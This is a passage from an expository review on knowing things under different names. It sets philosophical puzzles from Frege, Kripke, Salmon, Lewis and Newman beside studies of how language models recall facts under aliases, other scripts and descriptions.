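The models did better when they judged one word at a time, scoring from 0.60 to 0.77, so they could often apply the rule to a single word but had trouble putting together a complete list. Reasoning cut this gap from 0.26 to 0.01 in GPT-5.1. It helped less when there was no compact rule to follow. In a task where models wrote tests for computer programs from a description, the gap between judging and writing fell from 0.27 to 0.10 in Claude Opus and did not shrink in GPT-5.1.

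In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), models had to choose strategies in a market where sellers compete by location. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in about 30% of cases but carried it out in only one of 135. The newer GPT-5-mini carried it out more often. Under the best conditions, it described the right strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried it out in 25.9%, but in 14.8% of cases it described the right strategy without carrying it out.

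Some of the largest gaps concern other people's knowledge. A model might recognise that a shopper doesn't know the milk is spoiled, but still predict that she will put it back. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model identified what characters knew in 99.4% of cases on one benchmark, but applied this correctly in only 27.5%. On another benchmark the gap was at most 8.5 percentage points for every model, and on a third a Qwen model did better at one applied task than at the matching test of understanding. The researchers recovered part of the lost accuracy with several interventions.

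*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, relates potemkins to the distinction between formal competence (command of language) and functional competence (the ability to use language for something). It describes models' understanding in use as real but uneven. That seems to summarise these results better than the word "potemkin", which implies that the understanding is only apparent, because the same models often apply a concept correctly in another task or after reasoning.

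### What a name adds

Wu and colleagues also ran their experiment without the token X, so that the model memorised only "Kalindor Nowy Targ". The naming phase then did not help the model answer questions in new wordings. The model had memorised the pairs, but nothing in its memory marked them as instances of one relation, so what it learned about some of them did not extend to the rest. When the researchers used an ordinary wording in place of X, the model learned the next wording they taught it but got worse at the original one. The meaningless label worked better, probably because it had no earlier meaning to overwrite.

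The label did not determine how the paired names were related. In another test, the model learned which women were the mothers of which children. The researchers then trained it on false claims that 50 of these women were abusing their children. The model extended the accusation to the other 50 pairs, while still answering the original questions about mothers correctly. It had memorised that the two names in each pair belonged together in some way, and later training could attach a second relation to the same pairs.

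Treutlein and colleagues removed the label altogether. They trained GPT-3.5 on number pairs from two hidden functions, such as $x-1$ and $3x$, without naming the functions or hinting that there were two. The models learned to produce the right outputs almost perfectly. When asked to pick the two functions from a list, they did better than chance but still poorly. Mixing two functions also makes the task harder, so the missing names may not be the only reason for the poor results.

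A name for the relation thus lets the model use a fact to answer questions that share no wording with the text it came from. The model can answer "Which city is the seat of government in Kalindor?" with Nowy Targ only if it connects both the question and the memorised pair with the same relation. A name also lets the model tell someone else what the relation is, which a model that does well on the pairs can't necessarily do. But a model can describe a relation correctly without being able to apply it, as GPT-4o did with rhyme, so a test of the relation has to include new cases as well as a definition.

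## Philosophical accounts of knowing a thing under a name

Someone can know two names for a thing, use them correctly, and still not realise that both name the same thing. Philosophers have argued about cases like this for more than a century. They mostly ask what such a person believes, and leave aside what else a true belief needs to count as knowledge.

### Frege's puzzle

"Hesperus" is an old name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. Anyone can know that Hesperus is Hesperus without looking at the sky, but people needed astronomy to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. This is puzzling if a name contributes only the thing it names to a sentence. Both sentences would then express the same fact, that Venus is identical with itself, and nobody could learn anything from "Hesperus is Phosphorus".

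*Frege*, a set of teaching notes, gives a counterexample to the view that the informative sentence is about words and means that two names have the same bearer. Otto speaks only German, and he knows that the morning star is the evening star. He knows the astronomical fact but nothing about the English expressions "the morning star" and "the evening star", so the fact can't be about them. If the fact he knows were about German expressions instead, he and an English astronomer would have made different discoveries.

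The German logician Gottlob Frege gave the classic answer in *On Sense and Reference* (1892). He held that a name has both a reference, which is the thing it names, and a sense, which contains the "mode of presentation" of that thing. He illustrated this with three lines, a, b and c, that cross at one point. "The intersection of a and b" and "the intersection of b and c" refer to the same point but present it in different ways, and it takes a proof to show that the point is the same. "The evening star" and "the morning star" likewise share a reference but differ in sense.

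The sense of an ordinary name is harder to specify. On the usual reading of Frege, it is a description the speaker would give if asked who or what the name stands for. One person may think of Aristotle as the philosopher who taught Alexander the Great, and another as the philosopher from Stagira who studied with Plato. They refer to the same man but attach different senses to his name.

A simpler view, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, is that a name's only function is to refer to its bearer. "Cicero" and "Tully" are two names for one Roman orator, so on Mill's view "Cicero was bald" and "Tully was bald" express the same proposition. Yet a competent speaker may accept one sentence and reject the other. Many philosophers concluded that Mill was wrong and that the two names must differ in sense.

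Kripke (1979) pointed out in *A Puzzle about Belief* that senses of this kind often can't explain the difference. Many people who have heard of Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann could say only that each is a leading physicist. They attach the same description to both names but can still wonder whether the names belong to one person or two.

### Pierre and London

Kripke then showed that the same trouble arises without Mill's view. His argument needs only a story about a man named Pierre and two principles that people rely on whenever they report what someone believes. It runs as follows:

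1. Pierre lives in France and speaks only French. He has heard good things about London, and sincerely says "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty").
2. The disquotation principle: if a normal speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence, then the speaker believes what the sentence expresses. The French version of this principle gives us "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie".
3. The translation principle: if a sentence is true in one language, its translation into another language is also true. So Pierre believes that London is pretty.
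4. Pierre moves to an ugly part of London and learns English by talking to his neighbours, without translating from French. He calls the city "London", as they do, and sincerely says "London is not pretty". He doesn't realise that this is the city he calls "Londres", and he still assents to "Londres est jolie".
5. The English version of the disquotation principle tells us that Pierre believes that London is not pretty.
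6. Pierre therefore has contradictory beliefs.

The conclusion seems unfair to Pierre. Even if he were a brilliant logician, he couldn't find his mistake by logic alone, because he doesn't know that London is Londres.

A stronger version of the disquotation principle makes things worse. It adds that a speaker who isn't hiding anything will assent to a sentence if, and only if, they believe what it expresses. Pierre won't assent to "London is pretty", so he doesn't believe that London is pretty. But his French shows that he does. If $p$ is the proposition that London is pretty and $B$ stands for "Pierre believes that", the two versions give

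$$B(p)\wedge B(\neg p)\qquad\text{and}\qquad B(p)\wedge\neg B(p).$$

The formula on the left describes a man with contradictory beliefs, whereas in the one on the right we contradict ourselves in describing him.

Kripke considered four ways to describe Pierre after the move, and found something wrong with each:

- He no longer believes that London is pretty. But he hasn't changed his mind about anything he said in France.
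- He doesn't believe that London is not pretty. But his neighbours believe it, and he uses English just as they do. If an electric shock wiped out his memories of France, he would be exactly like them, and a shock that destroys memories can't give him a new belief.
- He believes neither. This combines the difficulties of the two previous answers.
- He believes both. Then he is guilty of a contradiction that he has no way to notice.

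The puzzle can arise with one name in one language, so banning the translation of names doesn't solve it. Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and agrees that Paderewski had musical talent. Later he hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski, who was the same man. Peter doubts that politicians are musical, so he concludes that there were two men of that name and says, of the prime minister, that Paderewski had no musical talent.

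Better descriptions don't help either. Suppose Pierre thinks of both "Londres" and "London" as the capital of the country where the Queen lives in Buckingham Palace. If he also thinks "Angleterre" and "England" name different countries, he can believe that each has its own queen and its own palace. To rule this out, a defender of descriptions would have to replace "England" with a description, then replace any names in that description, until no names were left. Kripke saw no good reason to think this could be done.

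Kripke left the puzzle unsolved and concluded only that the case of Cicero and Tully can't refute Mill, because the same absurdity follows from disquotation and translation alone. He granted that Pierre thinks the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and the city he calls "London" is not, and that this may even be a complete description of the situation. But he objected that it doesn't answer whether Pierre believes that London is pretty.

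### Senses, guises and belief reports

A follower of Frege can say that Pierre thinks of London under two senses, so the belief he expresses in French differs in content from the one he denies in English, and he is consistent. This reply fails if senses are descriptions and Pierre attaches the same description to both names. A defender who holds that senses are something else has to explain what they are.

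Translation is also a problem for this reply. In *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, Nathan Salmon describes one broadly Fregean solution that accepts "London is pretty" as a literal translation of "Londres est jolie", but denies that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is a literal translation of the corresponding French report. Salmon finds this implausible. Graeme Forbes, however, argues in a 1994 paper listed in a bibliography at The Logic Museum that the puzzle concerns only the difficulty of reporting a confused person's beliefs, and that a modern version of Frege's theory handles this best.

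Salmon's own solution keeps Mill's view of names and changes the account of belief. Salmon (1989), in *Illogical Belief*, proposes that people always take a proposition in some particular way, or under some guise. His relation BEL connects three things: a believer $A$, a proposition $p$ and a guise $x$. Ordinary belief requires only that some suitable guise exists:

$$A\text{ believes }p \iff \exists x\,[A\text{ is familiar with }p\text{ by means of }x\ \wedge\ \mathrm{BEL}(A,p,x)].$$

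A person withholds belief from $p$ if they are familiar with $p$ under some guise but don't agree to it under that guise. Someone can therefore believe $p$ and withhold belief from it at the same time.

Pierre accepts the proposition that London is pretty under his French guise and rejects it under his English one. On this account, he believes both that London is pretty and that it is not, but he is still rational because he holds these conflicting beliefs under different guises. The account also avoids the contradiction that he both has and lacks the belief that London is pretty, since his refusal to assent to "London is pretty" shows only that he withholds belief under his English guise. Salmon therefore accepts the original disquotation principle and rejects the strengthened one.

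A drawback of Salmon's view is that it makes many ordinary belief reports false. In the Superman stories, Lois Lane doesn't realise that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. According to Salmon, she does believe that Clark Kent is Superman, since she accepts "Superman is Superman", which expresses the same proposition. He thinks we are reluctant to say so partly because we use belief reports to convey the guise as well as the proposition, although the guise isn't part of what the words literally mean.

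This explains how we speak, but it uses guises to explain much of what Frege explained with senses. Salmon says little about what guises are, except that they must differ wherever a rational person's attitudes conflict. This condition guarantees that Pierre has two guises but doesn't explain what makes them distinct.

David Lewis accepted both reports about Pierre but denied that they settle what Pierre believes. Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, imagines a world in which Bristol was made beautiful and renamed, so that the French came to call it "Londres", while London decayed. In that world, Pierre hears about Bristol in France and then moves to London. Everything would seem to him as it actually does, and if someone told him that this was the real world, he would be surprised only that all his beliefs had turned out true. But London is not pretty in that world, so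 Pierre can't believe the proposition that London is pretty, even though we correctly report him as believing "that London is pretty".

Lewis considers the objection that what Pierre believes may depend partly on the city he is connected to, and not only on what is in his head. In that case his beliefs do contradict each other, but there is no reason to expect logic alone to reveal the contradiction, and the puzzle disappears. Lewis admits that he has no full account of how belief reports work, but his argument is strong against the assumption that the words after "believes that" always state the content of a belief. Kent Bach reached a similar conclusion in 1997 from the case of Paderewski.

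### Information available for one task only

Suppose that Pierre had also said in French that if New York is pretty, so is London. Judging by his words, he believes this and also that London is not pretty. Together these beliefs imply that New York is not pretty, but Pierre can't draw that conclusion because, as far as he knows, they concern different cities.

People often fail to connect things they know, even when no name has misled them. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) describe such a mind as fragmented, meaning that information is available to it for some purposes but not for others. They compare this with a telephone book, which makes it easy to find the number for a name. A reverse telephone book lists the same entries by number, so that it is easy to find the name. Someone with only the ordinary book has all the information needed to answer "Who has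 this number?", but might have to search hundreds of pages to find the answer.

Elga and Rayo's best-known example is the puzzle of whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people need a while to think of "dreamt", although they have long known the word and how to spell it. On hearing the answer, they could fairly say that they already knew it. Elga and Rayo conclude that solving the puzzle gives people no new information about English, but makes old information available for a new purpose.

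They represent a mind with an access table, which pairs each situation with the information available in it. The table here combines two of their examples, one about a man called Jack who half-remembers a neighbour and one about a witness who has seen a crime.

| Person | Situation | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Someone asks where Beatrice Ogden lives | She lives in apartment 23-H |
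| Jack | Someone asks who lives in apartment 23-H | None |
| Witness | Picking the criminal from a line-up | He had a thin, bearded face |
| Witness | Helping an artist to draw the criminal | He had a fat, beardless face |

A plain list of beliefs can't represent Jack. He should be able to fill in either blank, the name or the apartment, if he believes that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, and neither if he doesn't. The witness is confident both times, so her case isn't simple uncertainty about the beard. Elga and Rayo argue that any adequate description has to specify which information is available when. In their view, modes of presentation are one way to do this, because they in effect pair a proposition with a condition for accessing it.

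One objection is that access tables can become too detailed to explain anything. A table with a separate row for every wording of every question would only list what a person does in each situation. Saying that Jack can't answer a question because he has no access to the answer when someone asks it explains very little. Elga and Rayo reply that a good table has rows specific enough to capture how the person behaves but general enough to reveal a pattern. This is a reasonable standard, and Jack's table meets it, since it covers letters addressed to his neighbour as well as direct questions. But the table doesn't explain why he can recall the apartment from the name but not the name from the apartment. Elga and Rayo leave such mechanisms to cognitive science.

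*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from the view that the limits lie in how a thinker processes representations. That view offers a rival explanation of the word puzzle, in which people might have a single store of spellings and just need time to search it.

An access table for Pierre would have one row for questions in French and another for questions in English. Elga and Rayo prefer to say that someone has a belief if the table predicts enough of the behaviour we expect from a person who has it. Pierre shows only some of that behaviour, so there may be no definite answer to whether he believes that London is pretty. Elga and Rayo reject the rule that a person believes whatever is available on at least one row. Salmon would say that Pierre does believe that London is pretty, since for him one guise is enough.

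### Russell and Newman on structure

Kripke doubted that anyone could replace all names with descriptions. Bertrand Russell had thought that most names are disguised descriptions. He distinguished knowledge by acquaintance (direct awareness of a thing) from knowledge by description (knowing that exactly one thing fits some description). For example, we can know that someone is the tallest person alive without having met them or knowing their name.

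Descriptions usually connect an unfamiliar thing to familiar ones. Russell went further in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), arguing that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, not the intrinsic nature of the things in it. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman showed that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing.

Suppose that a relation $R$ holds between some members of a set $A$, and a relation $S$ between some members of a set $B$. The two systems have the same structure if we can pair off the members of $A$ and $B$ one to one, by some function $f$, so that

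$$R(x,y)\iff S(f(x),f(y)).$$

Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group. This doesn't require the people to resemble dots or knowing someone to resemble a line.

Now take a world that contains only a book, a box and a table. Suppose all we know about it is that there is some relation $R$ that forms a chain, in which one object bears $R$ to another, that object bears $R$ to the remaining one, and no other pair is related. We can always find such a relation by listing pairs:

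$$R_1=\{(\text{book},\text{box}),(\text{box},\text{table})\}.$$

If we swap the labels "book" and "table", we get another relation with the same structure:

$$R_2=\{(\text{table},\text{box}),(\text{box},\text{book})\}.$$

Three objects can be put in six orders, and each order gives a different chain. The claim that some such relation exists is therefore true of any three objects, and tells us only that there are three of them. Newman's general theorem is that a set of objects can be given any structure that its size allows. As *Is Structure Not Enough* explains, we should have to learn about the external world by experience, but on Russell's view the only thing left to learn would be the number of objects.

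Newman anticipated that Russell might reply that lists of pairs are not real relations. Suppose we name four objects a, α, β and γ, and we want a relation that holds between a and each of the other three, and between no other pair. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is such a relation, and it is more than a list of pairs. It is trivial, but someone who knows only which objects a relation connects cannot tell a trivial relation from an important one.

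The objection no longer applies once we know which relation is meant. If $R$ is "rests directly on", our description of the chain could be false. It also identifies the objects, since the table is the one that supports something and rests on neither of the others. Newman concluded that we must have direct knowledge of at least one relation among unperceived events, such as being close together in space, time and causation. He added that this gives up much of what made Russell's theory attractive, because a critic can ask why we shouldn't know other things directly too.

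Even a known relation doesn't always tell us which thing is which. Imagine that Ann, Bea and Cal sit at a round table, and the relation is "sits immediately to the left of":

$$L=\{(\text{Ann},\text{Bea}),(\text{Bea},\text{Cal}),(\text{Cal},\text{Ann})\}.$$

If we relabel Ann as Bea, Bea as Cal and Cal as Ann, we get the same three pairs. Someone who knew only the pattern of seating could not work out which of the three was Ann. They would need to learn something else about her or meet her.

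Russell answered Newman in a letter of 24 April 1928, and philosophers usually read it as a concession. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the published text, so it is less clear how Russell saw the objection.

### Conceptual role and reference

Some philosophers hold that a term gets its meaning largely from its role among other terms. Understanding "prime number", for instance, means knowing how it relates to "divisible", "whole number" and "one", and there is no object to point at. Piantadosi and Hill apply this view to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because their internal states can stand in the right relations to one another. On this view, whether a given model does so depends on those states,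 and can't be determined from its design and training data alone.

Piantadosi and Hill were replying to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who had imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to predict the messages two people send each other. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would not understand the messages, because it had never connected the words with things. Piantadosi and Hill object that this argument treats reference as if it determined meaning. "The evening star" and "the morning star" differ in meaning even though both refer to Venus.

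Newman's argument doesn't refute this view directly, because a conceptual role consists of particular relations, such as "follows from" or "is incompatible with", and not just some relation or other. But as with the three people at the round table, if two terms had exactly matching roles, nothing in the roles would determine which term applied to which thing. Real vocabularies are much less symmetrical, so exact matches may be rare. Even so, a unique place in a network of terms doesn't by itself connect a term to anything outside the network. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) concludes that even a theory based on inference needs some interaction with the world, as when someone points and says "this is a cat".

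Another view is that a name is connected to a thing through the name's history. On Kripke's account, people pass a name along a chain of communication, and each new speaker intends to use it for whatever the previous ones used it for. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that language models may inherit reference in a similar way, because the text they learn from has a history that connects it to things. In their example, Lucy has had no contact with the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and her only belief about him is false. She can still refer to him because she learned his name from people who used it for him.

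*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that this conclusion doesn't follow from the importance of history alone. Lucy can intend to refer to Peano without knowing anything about him, so her ignorance doesn't show that reference is possible without intentions. Kripke's account partly supports this objection, since his learner also has to intend to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated the objection and doubt that reference requires much communicative intention. The dispute is largely about how demanding such an intention is and whether a language model can have one.

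*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) follows Kripke in emphasising history and calls it wrong-headed to look for reference in a system's internal computations. Piantadosi and Hill emphasise role and argue for looking for meaning in internal states. The two approaches are compatible if they answer different questions. For example, Pierre's "Londres" and "London" refer to the same city because both names go back to it, but he gives different answers in French and English because the names play different roles in his thinking.

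## One entity under several names

Like Kripke's Pierre, a language model can give different answers about the same thing under two names, even within one language. When asked for David Guetta's occupation, Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, answers "DJ". When asked for the occupation of Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms, it answers "actor".

The model might have learned separate facts for each name, so that nothing it knows about "David Guetta" carries over to "Jack Back". In that case, its accuracy on questions that use one name should depend only on the training text that used that name. Or it might have learned one fact about the man, which it should be able to recall from either name. It's also possible that only some of what it learned under one name carries over to the other.

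### Changing only the name

The Guetta example comes from Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They built a test, RedirectQA, from Wikipedia's redirect pages, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article "The New York Times". Wikipedia labels many redirects by type, such as initialisms, birth names or misspellings. The researchers kept 33 types that are true variants of a name and left out others, such as book titles that redirect to the book's author.

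They then attached these names to facts from Wikidata and removed names that also belonged to another entity. This gave 14,672 facts in 16 relations, and 15,888 pairs of questions that differ only in the subject's name. One question in each pair uses the title of the subject's Wikipedia article, and the other uses a name that redirects to that article.

| Kind of redirect | Example | Stability of the answers |
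|---|---|---|
| Spelling variant | "Nicolas Sarközy" for Nicolas Sarkozy | Highest |
| Common error | "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo | Mostly in between |
| Alternative name or abbreviation | "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder | Lowest |

Nishida and colleagues tested 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and open models with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. Changing the name turned some right answers into wrong ones in every model. Larger models tended to be more consistent, but not in every family or for every kind of name. The models had particular trouble with initialisms and less with long versions of a name, perhaps because long versions often contain parts of the familiar one. Rewording the questions did not change this pattern much.

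A pilot study with Pythia-12B gives the exact counts for 14,489 pairs:

| | Right under the article title | Wrong under the article title |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the other name | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong under the other name | 2,821 | 6,775 |

The model was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of pairs. This figure makes the model look more reliable than it was, because it was wrong under both names in nearly half of all pairs, and those count as consistent. Of the 7,106 pairs it got right under the article title, it got 40% wrong under the other name.

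In 608 pairs, only the less usual name worked. Pythia-12B gave baseball as José García Castro's sport, but correctly answered "soccer" when asked about him as Pepillo II. Nishida and colleagues conclude that the title of a Wikipedia article is not always the best name to use with a model. Some of these cases may be lucky guesses, since a model that recognises neither name could still answer "soccer" for one of them. The answer "actor" for Jack Back also looks like a guess. Pythia-12B gave the same answer for the baseball player Stan Coveleski when his surname was misspelled as "Covaleski", so "actor" may be its default for occupations.

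### Counting the names in the training text

To find out whether models learn each name separately, Nishida and colleagues counted how often an entity occurred in the training text under any name, and how often it occurred under the name in the question. They could do this only for the ten models with public training data. The two counts tend to rise together, so the researchers used partial correlations, which measure how one count relates to accuracy after removing what the other explains. If $E$ is the logarithm of the entity's total count, $S$ that of the particular name's count and $A$ the accuracy, then

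$$\rho_{EA\cdot S}=\frac{\rho_{EA}-\rho_{ES}\,\rho_{SA}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ES}^2)(1-\rho_{SA}^2)}}.$$

The table gives the results for two of the models.

| Model | Name in the question | Total count, with the name's own count held fixed | Name's own count, with the total held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | Article title | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B | Redirect | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Article title | 0.113 | −0.032 |
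| OLMo 2 32B | Redirect | 0.065 | 0.114 |

If models learned separate facts for each name, the total count across all of an entity's names should add nothing once we know how often the name itself occurs. It added something in all ten models, for both article titles and redirects, so text about Guetta under his other names seems to help a model answer questions about "Jack Back". But for redirects, the name's own count usually mattered too, which it shouldn't if every name led equally well to a single fact.

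These correlations are weak and have other possible explanations. A sentence such as "David Guetta, also known as Jack Back, is a DJ" could teach the model the fact under each name separately. Well-known people may also have occupations that are easier to guess. The analysis covers only about 2,100 facts, because the researchers dropped names that their software did not find in the training text.

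How a text refers to an entity may also matter. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the entities mentioned in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, and trained models on the labelled text. For facts whose subject and answer often appeared together, their 1-billion-parameter model did somewhat better when more of the text named both explicitly. This is also only a correlation, but it suggests that a model learns less from a sentence that says "the team" than from one that names the Buffalo Bills.

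### Different names in similar sentences

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues compared hidden states from sentences that mention the same entity in different ways, such as "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" for one rugby team. They scored how well the hidden states grouped by entity, where 1 is a perfect grouping. Five models with up to 13 billion parameters averaged between 0.66 and 0.8, and ordinary word vectors scored much lower.

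The grouping develops in the early layers. Llama 2 7B's score rose from 0.3 before the first layer to 0.81 at layer 8, then declined in later layers. The models did worst with names that have little spelling in common, such as Saski Baskonia and Taugrés, two names for the same basketball team. Llama 2 7B scored about 0.5 in such cases.

The surrounding sentence must have helped, because the models processed all of it before the researchers took the hidden state. A question such as "What is Jack Back's occupation?" contains far fewer clues. A model might therefore connect "Jack Back" with Guetta in an article about house music but not in a short question.

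### Asking whether two names match

Nishida and colleagues also asked Pythia-12B directly about pairs of names, with questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" It accepted 33% of the true matches and rejected 71% of the false ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 52%, where guessing would give 50%. Yet in the pilot study, the same model often recalled a fact under both names, so it does not seem to need an explicit judgement that the names match to do this. The question format may also have hurt its performance, because Pythia-12B was not trained to follow instructions.

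Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, put a similar question to models that do have this training. They collected 601 pairs of names from Wikidata, each made up of a person's usual name and an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. Both names had to be on record in the Latin alphabet and in Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi. They matched each true pair with a false one that combined the names of two people, usually in the same occupation, such as Lady Gaga and Reese Witherspoon. The model saw both names and answered with one letter for "yes" or another for "no". The researchers asked each question in three wordings and swapped the letters to cancel out any preference for one letter.

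The table shows how many of the true pairs Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, accepted.

| Language of the question | Both names in Devanagari | Both names in Latin script |
|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 8.5% | 35.1% |
| Hindi | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| English | 28.2% | 56.3% |

Within each row, the people and the question stay the same and only the script of the names changes. The model rejected at least 99.6% of the false pairs in all six conditions, so almost all of its errors were "no" answers to true pairs.

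One possible cause is that Qwen's tokenizer splits a Devanagari name into about 16 tokens, but the usual Latin form into only about six. When Gopal and colleagues converted the names into Latin letters automatically, the number fell to between 8 and 10, but the model did not reliably improve. The conversion turned "Indira Gandhi" into "imdira gamdhi" and "George Eliot" into "jorja iliyata". With the usual Latin spellings, performance returned to its normal level for Latin script. The model probably needed a familiar spelling, not just fewer tokens.

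### A misplaced threshold

To score an answer, Gopal and colleagues took the difference between the model's scores for the two letters:

$$m=z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}}.$$

The model accepts a pair if $m$ is above zero. Suppose three true pairs have margins of −3, −2 and −1, and three false pairs have margins of −8, −7 and −6. The model rejects all six, although every true pair has a higher margin than every false one. If we add 4 to each margin, all six decisions are correct.

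Qwen2.5-7B's margins are less cleanly separated than this, but they show the same problem. The AUROC, a standard measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For Devanagari names in Marathi questions, the model's AUROC was 0.952 on the 120 people held back for testing.

Gopal and colleagues used a separate set of people to choose one constant, which they added to every margin in the test set. They compared the result with a probe they had trained only on hidden states from Latin-script names.

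| Decision rule, Marathi questions | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 5.8% | 0.8% | 52.5% |
| Margin plus one constant | 80.8% | 5.0% | 87.9% |
| Probe on hidden states | 88.3% | 1.7% | 93.3% |

The constant closed 87% of the gap between the model and the probe. It contains no information about any person and can't change the order of the margins. If the model had no information that distinguished true pairs from false ones, the two groups would have had similar margins and no constant would have helped. Most of the wrong decisions therefore come from a misplaced threshold.

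The threshold doesn't explain the whole difference between scripts. Ranking was also slightly worse in Devanagari, by 0.037 for Marathi questions, and a constant correction can't fix that. The threshold is a problem in Latin script too, since Qwen2.5-7B rejected most true pairs there when the question was in Marathi. The small Google model Gemma-2-2B made the opposite error. With Devanagari names and Marathi questions, it accepted 92% of the true pairs but also 75% of the false ones.

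A second test used Malayalam, a language of southern India with its own script. Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 5.3% of 374 true pairs when both names were in Malayalam script, but its AUROC was 0.925. Most of the Malayalam spellings were machine-generated. A Malayalam speaker checked them, but they may still have been rare or absent in the model's training data.

### Knowledge of a person or similar spelling

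A good ranking doesn't prove that the model knows who the people are. Many birth names and aliases share a surname or other letters with the usual name, while the names in the main test's false pairs did not. A simple classifier that compared only the spelling of the two names reached a balanced accuracy of 93.3%, the same as the probe and better than the model with the added constant.

Gopal and colleagues therefore built new false pairs whose names were more alike. In Marathi, the spelling classifier then fell to 79.6%, while a probe at the question mark reached 90.8%. This is evidence that the hidden states contain more than a comparison of letters. But only 25 of the 120 test items could be closely matched for similarity, and the probe could be using subtler spelling patterns or the familiarity of the names. The threshold result shows that the model had information it did not use, some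 of which may be about spelling.

To help locate where this information affects the decision, Gopal and colleagues used activation patching on Marathi questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong with names in Devanagari and right with names in Latin script. They copied hidden states from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the state at the second name raised the margin by 2.66 on average, compared with 0.12 at the first. The model can first compare the two names at the second one, and the effect stayed at that position when the researchers swapped the names. Adding an average correction there raised the share of true pairs that the model accepted for new people from 6.5% to 33.5%, while it still rejected 98.5% of false pairs. Adding a constant to the margin worked nearly as well, so the correction seems to work mostly by moving the threshold.

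### Descriptions in place of names

A description can also pick out an entity without naming it. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) gave models one fact about an unnamed subject and asked which of several other facts was true of the same subject. A second version of the question included the subject's name.

| Model | Entertainers | With the name | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Famous | 96.8% | 95.4% |
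| GPT-5.4 | Little known | 77.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Famous | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Little known | 78.4% | 61.7% |

Maharjan and Liu conclude that all models of this kind depend on names to retrieve facts. The results for famous entertainers hardly support such a general claim. The drop for little-known ones is large, but part of it may come from the extra step of identifying the subject.

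Models sometimes take this step by writing the name in their reasoning. Maharjan and Liu selected 50 questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly and told it not to mention the subject's name while reasoning. Its accuracy fell to 63%. Some of this drop may have other causes, since a model doesn't always repeat a correct answer and an unusual instruction can itself lower accuracy. Still, writing the name seems to help the model get from one fact to another.

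### When the name does not come

Naming something from its description reverses the usual direction of recall, and models often have trouble with reversed facts. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, gave three small open models descriptions of 200 ordinary objects and studied what happens inside a model when it fails to name the object. The study concerns words for kinds of things, not names of individuals, but it raises the same question of whether a model can have information about something without producing its name.

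The model failed to name some objects from their descriptions but could pick out the right description when given the name. To see what the hidden states contained, Cárdenas Piepereit took the state after a description followed by "This object is called" and compared it with the states for the right name and for ten other names of similar familiarity. The score is 1 if the right name is the closest match, 1/2 if it is second, and so on, so guessing would average about 0.27.

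| Model | Objects named | Not named, but description picked out | Average score at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 30 | 65 | 0.76 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 148 | 33 | 0.90 |
| Phi-3-mini | 138 | 39 | 0.91 |

The states therefore contained information that predicted the name. Other methods gave less clear evidence of this. When Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the states into a prompt meant to make the model put them into words, the right name scored little better than chance. Copying the states of the whole description into another prompt made the name much more likely, but this is close to copying the description itself. Copying only the last token's state had almost no effect halfway through the network but a substantial effect three-quarters of the way through.

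The study then compared objects that a model had failed to name with similar ones it had named. The two groups' similarity scores did not differ significantly. Copying the description's states raised the probability of the right name less for the objects the model had failed to name, so the information about their names seems to have been weaker but not absent.

The main test compared how consistent the models' internal states were across a description and its paraphrase for named and unnamed objects, and the result was mixed. In Phi-3-mini, the states for unnamed objects were about as consistent as those for named ones. In SmolLM2-1.7B they were less consistent, but this difference did not hold up in all the further checks. Qwen2-0.5B had too few comparable pairs to draw a conclusion. Only Phi-3-mini therefore gives reasonable evidence that a model's internal state for an object can remain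 stable across descriptions when naming fails.

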